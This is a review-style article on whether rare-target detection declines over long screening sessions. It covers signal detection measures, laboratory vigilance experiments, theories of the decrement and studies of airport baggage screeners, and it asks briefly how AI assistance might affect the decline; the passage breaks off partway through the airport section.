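# Vigilance decline in long visual screening work, and whether AI assistance worsens or relieves it

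## What the vigilance decrement is and how detection is measured

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of one bag after another, and almost none of the bags holds a weapon. Radiologists who read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and doctors who use a camera to look for polyps in the bowel also examine many images with few targets, and missing a target has serious consequences. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who watch a display for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which they call the vigilance decrement. Many screeners now have software that examines the same images. This raises the questions of whether detection actually falls over a working session in these jobs, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) relieves the decline or makes it worse.

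A vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare targets, or a slowing of responses, as time on task grows. Time on task is how long a person has worked, or how many images they have viewed, since their last break. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of about 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) call the decline ubiquitous in long watches, though one of the classic experiments they describe showed no fall in detections. The decline can begin within five minutes, according to Gyles, Yamani and McCarley in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. A screener who misses three weapons in ten throughout a shift has a serious problem, but it is not a vigilance decrement because performance does not decline over time.

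### Sleepiness, time of day and eye strain

Several other things can lower detection late in a shift, and field studies often don't separate their effects from the decrement. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish vigilance from arousal, the bodily state of being awake and responsive, and from alertness, its psychological counterpart. Vigilance is the monitoring of something for a rare and critical event, whereas arousal and alertness have no particular object. A person can therefore be wide awake and still stop monitoring. The states affect one another, however. Vigilance varies with the body's daily rhythm, and lack of sleep makes the decrement worse.

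Time on task and time of day advance together, which makes their effects hard for researchers to separate. If every officer starts at six in the morning, poor detection in the fourth hour may reflect the time on task, the early start or the approach of lunch. Staggered starting times help to distinguish these causes. Breaks also help, because a break sets time on task back to zero but barely changes the time of day or the amount of lost sleep.

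Eye strain is harder to isolate in this way, because sore eyes and blurred focus also build up during close work and ease with rest. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Klein and Feltmate point out that decrements also occur when people listen for sounds or wait for touches.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Each decision about an image has one of four outcomes. If a target is present, the person either finds it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If the image is harmless, the person either passes it or raises a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of targets that the person finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that the person calls suspicious.

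The hit rate alone is a poor guide to what has changed in the person, because an officer who called every bag suspicious would have a perfect hit rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that much vigilance research has nevertheless relied on it, and so has failed to distinguish changes with different causes.

Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, can separate them. The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some evidence that a target is there. Images with targets give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, and some harmless bags look more suspicious than some bags with weapons. The amounts of evidence from the two kinds of image form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off.

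Discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the person tells targets from harmless images. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, which sets how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. A higher criterion means fewer hits and fewer false alarms. In the original papers, "sensitivity" usually means d′ in psychology and the hit rate in medicine (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

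Researchers calculate both numbers from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 80% gives about 0.84 and 10% gives about −1.28.

Suppose that in the first hour a screener has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is about 0.22. In the second hour the hit rate drops to 70%. If the false alarm rate has also dropped, to about 5.5%, d′ is still 2.12 and c has risen to 0.54. This screener sees the difference between weapons and hairdryers as well as before but now wants more evidence before stopping a bag. If the false alarm rate has stayed at 10%, d′ has dropped to about 1.81, and the screener really has become worse at telling the two apart. (In that case c also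 goes up, to 0.38, although the screener treats harmless bags exactly as before. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves draw together.)

### Lapses, and the limits of two numbers

A third possible cause of the same ten-point drop in hits is lapses, moments when the screener is not attending to the display at all because of a distraction, a daydream or a second or two of sleep. If the screener works in the second hour exactly as in the first, except that one image in eight goes by during a lapse and passes as harmless, hits fall from 80% to 70% and false alarms from 10% to 8.75%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.88 and a c of 0.42, as if the screener had become both less able and more cautious, although neither is true of the images the screener did look at. Klein and Feltmate note more generally that a stretch without responses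 is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of discriminability.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Hour two, stricter criterion | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Hour two, poorer discriminability | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Hour two, lapses on one image in eight | 70% | 8.75% | 1.88 | 0.42 |

Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no task yields only two figures, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Gyles and colleagues observe that these cannot determine four unknowns: discriminability, criterion, the rate of lapses, and how often people guess "yes" during a lapse.

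Very low false alarm rates also make d′ hard to estimate. A careful screener might record no false alarms in either hour while hits fall from 80% to 70%. The z of zero is infinite, so analysts commonly substitute a small value such as 1%, and d′ then appears to drop from 3.17 to 2.85. But the true false alarm rate may have fallen from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 500, with false alarms too rare to show up in a modest sample. In that case, only the criterion has shifted. Skinner and Giesbrecht regard this floor effect as a major limitation of vigilance research. The problem is at least as troublesome in real screening, where researchers often have few targets to count as well.

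One way to distinguish a change of criterion, a loss of discriminability and lapses is to vary how strong the targets are. An experimenter can then plot the share of "yes" answers against target strength, which normally gives an S-shaped curve, and compare the curves from early and late in the session. A change of criterion shifts the curve sideways, a loss of discriminability makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top end, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious targets.

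*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this method to 356 people who watched 40 pairs of dots a minute and reported any pair that was too far apart. Over time their criterion rose and they lapsed more often, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of discriminability. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, also pointed to changes in criterion and lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that many reported losses of d′ may be artefacts, but they think it is unwarranted to conclude that discriminability never declines. Their caution seems right for now, since the newer method has been applied to only a few laboratory tasks.

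### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A supervisor who counts only missed weapons could not tell the three versions of hour two apart, but each calls for a different response. If the screener's criterion has become stricter, new instructions, different rewards or more frequent targets may lower it again, though false alarms will also increase. If discriminability has worsened, better images or a slower pace could help, but they would do little for a screener who is looking at the screen and thinking about something else. The natural remedies for such lapses are breaks or some way of detecting that attention has wandered.

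The effect of a remedy can also give a clue to the cause. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave 595 students a nine-minute task in which they pressed a key for a zero and ignored the letter D, printed forwards or backwards. Each character appeared for 40 milliseconds. The task paused for about ten seconds after each of the first four blocks, and half the students saw their accuracy score while the others saw only that the block was over. d′ fell by about 0.17 per block without feedback and about 0.03 with it. This difference is hard to explain if the decline comes from depleted mental energy, because an accuracy score has no obvious way to restore it. The result does not settle which of the three changes occurred. False alarms hardly changed during the task, so nearly all of the fall in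 d′ came from hits, and the doubts about floor effects and lapses therefore apply here too.

### Why people miss rare targets more often

Target prevalence, the share of images that contain a target, has its own large effect on detection. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and up to 30% when one display in a hundred did, according to *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017). Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

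Haste explains part of the effect. People answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare, and some misses are mistaken keypresses that they would correct if they could. But the effect persisted when experimenters told people to slow down, made them wait before answering or gave them a key to undo a mistake. Two other changes seem to matter more. First, the criterion rises. In later experiments by Wolfe and his colleagues, rarity made people less willing to report a target but left d′ unchanged. Second, people stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking studies found that most misses at low prevalence occurred because the searcher ended the search before looking at the target, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* likewise describes searchers who look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

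The low-prevalence effect also occurs in experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer. The miss rate in the clinic was about 30%, more than double the rate in the session. The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because the readers in the session knew they were taking part in a study. Kunar and colleagues also cite other clinical work in which prevalence made little difference. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the laboratory findings, and real prevalence is very low, at 0.86% of screening mammograms in the United Kingdom according to Kunar and colleagues. The effect is also hard to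 reduce, according to the survey of attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

A low-prevalence effect can be present from the first image of the day, so it is not in itself a decrement, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A newcomer who expects many targets and meets almost none will gradually demand more evidence before reporting one, and hits will fall with time on task for that reason alone. Gyles and colleagues think this adaptation explains many of the criterion shifts in vigilance experiments. An experienced radiologist already knows how rare cancer is and so has less adjusting to do.

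### Vigils and inspection

Most of what psychologists know about the decrement comes from vigils, tasks in which the signals are brief, the machine sets the pace, and the watcher cannot go back to a missed signal. Norman Mackworth's wartime studies of radar watching are the model for such experiments. In the feedback study, students saw a new character about once a second and had no chance to look again.

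In an inspection task such as mammography, the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on to the next case, as Wolfe (2016) stresses in contrasting screening with the older vigilance work. A reader whose mind wanders for five seconds may take five seconds longer without missing anything. Control over the pace can also help, since Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better in vigilance tasks when they decide when the next stimulus appears. But a reader can also stop searching too soon, a mistake that hardly exists in a vigil with a single central signal. A decline over a long session might therefore shorten reading times before it lowers the hit rate.

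Radiology researchers use eye movements to divide the misses in such work into three types: the reader never looked at the target, looked at it for less than about half a second and failed to recognise it, or studied it at length and decided it was harmless. By the traditional estimate, the three types are about equally common. Many jobs fall between a vigil and an inspection. A baggage officer can stop the belt, but passengers are waiting. In endoscopy, a polyp stays in place, but the camera moves past it.

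### Three uses of AI

In marking, AI or other automation highlights suspicious places in an image that a human reader also inspects. Marks clearly help with targets the reader would never have looked at, and less clearly with targets the reader looks at but misjudges. They can also do harm. In laboratory studies by Kunar and colleagues, in which volunteers searched mammograms, correct marks reduced misses, but volunteers missed a large proportion of the cancers when the marks were wrong.

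In pre-screening, also called triage, software sorts or removes images before a person reads them. Suppose that 10,000 mammograms include 86 with cancer, and that software removes half of the images, including two with cancer by mistake. The radiologist then has half as many images to read, and the prevalence rises from 0.86% to 1.7%, which is still very low. Even a fully alert radiologist will miss the two cancers that the software removed, because nobody reads those images.

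Prompting means telling the person to slow down, look again or pay attention, whether or not the system has found a target. For example, an alarm may sound when a doctor withdraws the camera too quickly. Prompts are meant to reduce lapses and hurried searches, and the person still judges what is on the screen.

Automation introduces its own errors. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants and so missing its failures, as when a reader skims the unmarked parts of an image and overlooks a cancer there. Automation bias is following automated advice when it is wrong, for instance by calling a patient back because of a mark on healthy tissue. Either might grow with time on task if tired people rely more on the system, but this has to be tested directly. A study that compares readers with and without AI over a year measures the average effect of the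 AI, while a study of long sessions without AI measures the effect of time. Researchers have to vary both AI use and time on task to find out whether AI changes the decline, and few have done so.

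## Mackworth's clock test and 75 years of laboratory vigils

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their radar screens for blips from German submarines. The observers were extensively trained and had obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His experiments and most later laboratory work varied time on task, not AI assistance.

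### The clock test

In Mackworth's clock test, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as twelve double jumps in 20 minutes, or one step in a hundred. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually. Shalev calls the early fall drastic, though it was more sudden than large.

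Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered performance overall, but detection rose sharply once the message arrived. A third group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told these participants to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

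Klein and Feltmate add that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This is slightly puzzling, because the telephone message was also an exhortation. Perhaps the call worked because it interrupted the watch, whereas participants already knew about the danger zone. A single call is not enough to separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the words.

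Later experiments confirmed the general shape of the curve. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the combined results of 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a light that grows brighter, the loss was small, developed quickly and was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when the eye had to follow something that moved, as in the clock test, and Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue.

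But he was unhappy with the evidence and wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established". Most experimenters gave participants very little practice. Few had measured how well a fresh observer could detect the signal, and in some studies people did better during the vigil than in the test beforehand. Many averaged detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the fastest changes in performance.

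Not every long watch produces a decline. The psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues used complex displays with between 6 and 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. But when Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal onward. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that training may reconcile such results. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a discrimination over several hundred trials until it became automatic performed steadily, and performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. An X-ray of a packed suitcase is closer to Adams's displays than to a clock face, so the clock test is an uncertain guide to baggage screening.

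### A stricter criterion or a loss of d′?

Until the early 1960s, researchers mostly counted hits. They thought false alarms were guesses and that a simple correction could remove their influence. At a 1961 symposium, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that this was wrong and explained signal detection theory. He suspected that people's criterion for reporting a signal rose during a watch, while their ability to tell signals from other events did not get worse.

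Two papers published in 1963 disagreed about whether d′ falls during a vigil. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a rising criterion and no loss of d′, although hits did not fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand swept continuously and sometimes paused briefly. In their experiments d′ fell, even when participants had to choose which of several intervals contained the signal, a procedure in which the criterion should not matter. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment, using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. Participants rated their confidence at every flash, and d′ again did not decline.

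The type of task seemed to matter. As Klein and Feltmate recount, Jane Mackworth later compared the sweeping clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one and found a loss of d′ only with the sweeping hand. She found a loss with flashing lights only when the flashes came quickly. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets could draw on about 30 further studies, roughly half of them from industry. In almost all cases, a stricter criterion accounted for at least part of the decline, and often for all of it. When the loss of d′ was statistically significant, it was around 20%.

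Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule for when this would happen. He distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which everything needed for the judgement is present at once, from successive tasks, in which the person compares each item with a remembered standard. In his review of earlier studies, d′ declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate (many items per minute), and not in all of them.

He then tested the rule with sounds, played at either 15 or 30 a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous task, participants listened for a tone within a burst of noise. In the successive task, they heard the tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that the criterion rose in each, but d′ fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

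The rule did not hold up well when See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They measured the loss as the difference in d′, or a similar index, between the first and last periods of a vigil, divided by a measure of error, and found a mean loss of 0.71. They separated sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters or digits.

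| Kind of task | Mean loss at a low event rate (number of conditions) | Mean loss at a high event rate (number of conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous, cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive, sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive, cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

(The figures, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce them, cover 136 conditions and average about 0.64.)

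The largest loss of sensitivity (d′) was in slow simultaneous tasks, though that figure comes from only seven conditions. Under Parasuraman's rule, only successive tasks with a high event rate should show a substantial loss. See and colleagues concluded that d′ declines in many situations. Event rate still mattered in their further analysis, but a faster pace was associated with a much larger loss in only two of the four kinds of task. In successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest.

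The figure of 0.71 probably makes the loss look larger than it would on the more familiar scale of differences between individuals, because the error term for a change over time normally leaves out stable differences between people. A more serious problem is that pooling many studies cannot remove a bias that most of them share.

### When false alarms are close to zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that a floor effect in false alarms can bias the results, making a rise in the criterion look like a loss of d′. Modern vigilance tasks tend to be short and easy, so people make hardly any false alarms.

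Suppose an observer judges 200 items in ten minutes, of which 10 are signals. At first the observer finds 9 signals and raises one false alarm among the 190 harmless items, which gives a d′ of about 3.84. Half an hour later the observer is more cautious, but no worse at telling the items apart, and finds 7 of 10 signals. For d′ to stay at 3.84, the false alarm rate must now be about 1 in 2,200 harmless items, or one false alarm in just under two hours. Ten minutes of data will very likely contain none. If the researcher follows the common practice of counting zero as half a false alarm, d′ appears to fall to 3.31.

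The problem disappears with a harder task. If hits again fall from 9 to 7 while false alarms fall from 57 to 19, d′ stays at 1.81 and the change in criterion is clear.

Thomson and his colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which people responded whenever a word named a four-legged creature. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, while for the second group some were lures that named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers analyzed all the responses, d′ appeared to decline in both groups. When they compared only targets and lures, the criterion still rose but d′ did not decline.

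Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, replied that near-zero false alarm rates distort the criterion as well as d′, because both are calculated from the same model. In the example above, the observer's c appears to rise from 0.64 to 1.13, but it actually rises to about 1.40. So a low false alarm rate is no reason to favour a change in criterion over a loss of d′ as the explanation. Fraulini and colleagues also considered the word task too unlike ordinary vigilance tasks to settle the question, and pointed out that the loss appears with A′, an alternative to d′ that does not assume bell curves.

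The first of these points is sound, but it leaves the older studies inconclusive. The appeal to A′ is weaker. In simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true discriminability stayed the same.

Progress since then has come mainly from better data. When McCarley and Yamani compared early and late response curves for signals of varying strength, they found all three changes: a loss of d′, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues note that later studies with the same method found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The stricter criterion is therefore the most consistent finding in this literature, and lapses have good recent support. The loss of d′ is the most doubtful of the three, at least in the tasks tested this way.

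Two papers from 2025 propose next steps. Klein and Feltmate want researchers to repeat the task classifications of Parasuraman and of See and colleagues, using measures that low false alarm rates and lapses cannot distort. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which most images appear for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120. People respond only to the longer ones, and detection drops within three minutes. Experimenters can therefore produce the decline several times in one session and collect much more data than from a two-hour watch. False alarms are still rare in this task, so Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the instructions, rewards or target prevalence to make people more willing to respond. When they wrote, nobody had reported trying this with the task.

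### Depleted resources

The most popular explanation of the decrement is that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them. This predicts steeper declines on harder tasks, which several studies have found. Lack of sleep, which should leave fewer resources available, also makes the decline worse.

There is also some physiological evidence. Fraulini and colleagues cite studies in which the speed of blood flow in the brain rose at the start of a vigil and then fell, and it fell more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. However, the slower blood flow might be a result of people paying less attention rather than the cause.

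Resource theory does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. If observers had run out of resources after an hour, it is hard to see how a short message could have restored them. A defender could say that people keep a reserve for occasions that seem to matter, but would then need to specify how large the reserve is and when people draw on it. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) similarly describes resource depletion as at best a "qualitative and vague" model.

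### Underload and mindlessness

Underload theories hold that vigils are too dull rather than too demanding, so people get bored, stop making an effort and respond by routine. Ian Robertson and his colleagues designed a task to encourage routine responding, in which participants press a key for every ordinary item and hold back when a target appears, so that pressing becomes a habit.

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) used this design to test the idea. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as inspectors in an electronics factory. They saw 20 parts a minute, each for a fifth of a second, and one part in 20 was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts, as in a normal vigil, while the other half pressed it only for good parts. If the second version made people withdraw their effort, they should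 have found it less taxing.

Both groups rated the workload near the upper end of the scale, almost identically and far above the ratings of other students who had sorted playing cards for four minutes. Hits fell in both groups, and more steeply in the normal version. The ratings are good evidence against the idea that vigils are effortless, but weaker evidence for depletion, because only 16 students in each group rated the workload, and only once, at the end. Work can also be tiring throughout without using up a particular mental resource. Both groups finished less engaged than the card sorters, which fits a theory of boredom quite well.

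Other results favour the underload theory. People have sometimes performed better when researchers made a monitoring task more varied or added a second task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which the easy and demanding versions of a task produced a marked decrement but the intermediate version produced none. This would reconcile the two theories, since both too little and too much work would cause a decrement, but the finding does not always replicate.

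### Mind-wandering and the control of attention

People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as a vigil goes on. Resource-control theory builds on this observation. It assumes that the supply of mental resources stays constant and that the mind wanders unless something keeps it on the task. According to the theory, the person becomes less able to keep it there, so a growing share of those resources goes to daydreams.

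To test this, researchers have measured control of attention and vigilance in the same session, for example by asking people to judge the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. One study found that people whose control declined more also had a larger vigilance decrement, but the correlation was fairly small. Another found no decline in control. Hemmerich and colleagues consider the theory promising but not extensively tested, and find its explanation of why control should weaken rather abstract.

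A related proposal is that people continually weigh the task against other things they could be doing, without necessarily being aware of it. Missing a signal in a laboratory has almost no consequences, so daydreaming soon becomes the better option. This would explain why a reward or a telephone call can help, and perhaps why the benefit of rewards has been brief. Both accounts explain lapses more easily than they explain a steady rise in the criterion.

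### Falling expectations

The rising criterion is easier to explain if people are learning how rare the signals are. James Deese suggested in 1955 that observers keep a running average of what they have seen and use it to predict what will come next. Teichner noted that in many experiments signals come much more often in practice than in the vigil, so participants start out expecting too many.

The British researcher Angus Craig examined 30 published studies to see whether this had happened. At the start of a vigil, participants typically reported more signals than there were. The ratio of reports to signals then fell towards one, so hits and false alarms both declined. Experiments that varied the frequency of signals during practice also support the theory. People who had practised with frequent signals detected more signals in the main test than people who had practised with rare ones,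 whatever the frequency in that test.

Fraulini and colleagues stress that Craig saw this adjustment as a by-product of poor training. If he was right, much of the classic decrement might disappear in observers who know the true signal frequency from the start. But expectation can hardly explain all of the decrement, because Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, and a break would not make them forget how rarely the pointer jumped.

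Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single theory would explain all the findings. The results described here support that view, since falling expectations best explain the criterion, wandering attention best explains lapses, and neither explains much of the loss of d′ in fast and difficult tasks.

### Do the experiments create the decrement?

Peter Hancock raised a more basic objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). He called the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, it appears because people are forced to monitor a display they don't want to watch, and it is a mistake to treat it as a limit on human capacity.

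Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines occur outside the laboratory. Drivers of automated cars become worse at noticing critical events over time, even in realistic conditions where safety is at stake, and studies of surveillance and military monitoring have found the same pattern. The Air Force had also noticed the problem in its radar observers before Mackworth built his clock. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rats and jumping spiders responded less over time, and stimulants such as caffeine reduced the decline in both.

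These replies show that the decrement is not confined to bored students, but they do not fully answer Hancock. The radar observers were under orders, and automated cars leave drivers with a monitoring task that few would choose. People who watch something for their own reasons, at their own pace, might show no decline. By 2017, Hancock's *On The Nature Of Vigilance* was describing vigilance as "alive and growing in importance" because automation leaves people with more monitoring to do. The distinction between chosen and imposed watching may matter less to an employer than to a psychologist, because a baggage officer on a fixed shift is also watching a display that somebody else has imposed.

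## Airport baggage screeners on the X-ray, from 20 minutes to four hours

At an airport checkpoint, screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which ones a colleague should search by hand. They look for guns, knives and homemade bombs among chargers and shoes, and also stop bottles of water. Serious threats are extremely rare, and a decision typically takes about four seconds.

Researchers have tested how time on task affects professional screeners in sessions of 20 minutes to four hours. None of these studies compared work with and without automated help.

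A 2015 European Union regulation limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, after which they take a ten-minute break or move to another task. The limit still applied when Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues reported a trial of longer sessions in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023). An airport security expert consulted for Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), said the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance experiments. American screeners have worked for up to 30 minutes at a time, a limit whose origin Speed, Silva and colleagues call unclear in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*.

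Airports have a practical reason to want longer sessions. Some now send the X-ray images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and screeners lose time walking between the two whenever they change tasks.

### Measuring detection with fictional threats

Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure how often its screeners find them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts pre-recorded images of threats into about 1–4% of the X-rays of passengers' bags. It records whether the screener reports each fictional threat and immediately shows the screener the result. Airports use these records to calculate hit rates. TIP is also meant to keep screeners attentive.

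The software chooses the threat and its position at random, so some fictional threats are much harder to find than others, and chance strongly affects a hit rate based on only a few of them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners saw over four years. They needed about 100 per screener before 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between people.

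At that airport, 2.9% of bags received a fictional threat, or about 100 in every 3,400. A screener who views five bags a minute meets about three fictional threats in 20 minutes. That is too few to trace one person's decline through a single session, so researchers have to pool hundreds or thousands of sessions.

Realism is another weakness. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the TIP images looked unrealistic, and a screener may notice an odd edge without recognising the weapon. Still, in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners with higher TIP hit rates found more of the items. But screeners overall found a smaller share of these items than of the TIP images, so TIP probably overstates how many real threats they would catch.

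The most serious limitation for vigilance research is that many TIP systems do not measure false alarms. They may record how many bags the screener rejects, but some of those bags do contain a forbidden bottle or knife. Without a false alarm rate, researchers cannot tell what caused a fall in hits.

### Four hours, two hours and one hour with simulated bags

Simulated screening avoids this problem because the researcher knows what is in every bag. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (2007), Ghylin, Drury and colleagues analysed the responses of 66 working screeners to simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The screeners worked without scheduled breaks for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first.

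False alarms were already lower in the second hour than in the first. The drop in hits became statistically significant only in the third hour. A′, the alternative to d′, did not change, and the researchers concluded that the criterion had risen.

Screeners also became faster. The researchers used a mathematical model to divide response times into time spent searching the image and time for everything else, including judging what the search had found. Search time fell after the first hour, but the time spent judging threats that screeners identified correctly did not. Practice alone would probably have shortened both, so the screeners seem to have cut their searches short.

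The paper multiplies the hit and false alarm rates by an arbitrary constant for security reasons, so readers can't tell how much detection fell. The data are also grouped into one-hour blocks, so they don't show what happened around the 20-minute mark.

A test by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, could have filled both gaps. Speed and colleagues had 187 officers at six airports judge bags for two hours without a break while cameras tracked their eyes. Each officer judged 467 bags on average, and about one in ten contained a threat. The researchers had X-rayed 99 bags both with and without a threat inside, so they could calculate d′ and the criterion from closely matched images for each five- or ten-minute block. But in November 2019, Speed and colleagues said they could not share the results. The simulator also showed the boxes that the X-ray machine draws around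 suspicious objects, but the experiment did not compare bags with and without this help.

A 2020 experiment, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the European rule more directly. As Buser describes it, 71 professional screeners worked through an hour of X-ray images. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, a few weeks apart, once with threats in half the bags and once in one bag in eight. A new set of images began every five minutes, and only the first 24 in each set counted, so fast and slow screeners were judged on the same bags.

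Discriminability did not decline in either group, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. Breaks made no difference to detection, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. (An experiment that combined break schedules with automated threat detection also found no benefit from particular schedules, but its participants were novices.)

False alarms did change after the first 20 minutes, becoming more common when half the bags contained a threat and less common when one in eight did. The researchers had told the screeners how often threats would appear, but the screeners apparently adjusted their criterion only after experiencing that frequency themselves. This fits the theory that expectations drive the criterion. A general loss of effort would not easily explain why false alarms increased in one condition and decreased in the other.

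The experiment also supported earlier doubts about using d′ for baggage. The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves of evidence are equally wide. But some threats are obvious and others are almost invisible, so the curve for bags with threats is probably wider. A related measure, da, allows for this:

da = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with threats. If the curves are equally wide, s is 1 and da equals d′. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.65, close to the value of about 0.6 in earlier work.

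Suppose that s is 0.6 and that a screener who finds 80% of threats with 10% false alarms becomes more cautious but no worse at telling bags apart. If hits fall to 70%, false alarms fall to about 3.5%, and the calculated d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.33. So d′ could stay stable even when a screener has become both more cautious and worse at telling bags apart. Buser notes that researchers have questioned the use of A′ for X-ray images as well, which makes the four-hour study's conclusion less secure.

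Even the lower of the two prevalences was much higher than at a real checkpoint, and missing a simulated bomb had no real consequences. The absence of a decline over an hour in these conditions was a good reason to try longer sessions at an airport, but not enough to change the rule.

### Time on task in live screening

Evidence from live work is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* cites only four real-world studies of the vigilance decrement, one of them in baggage screening. Two analyses of TIP records from normal airport operations add to this evidence.

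In the older of the two studies, *When and why threats go undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez used four months of records from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Screeners' hit rate stayed stable when they viewed no more than the median of 5.4 images a minute. When they viewed more, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, according to Buser and colleagues.

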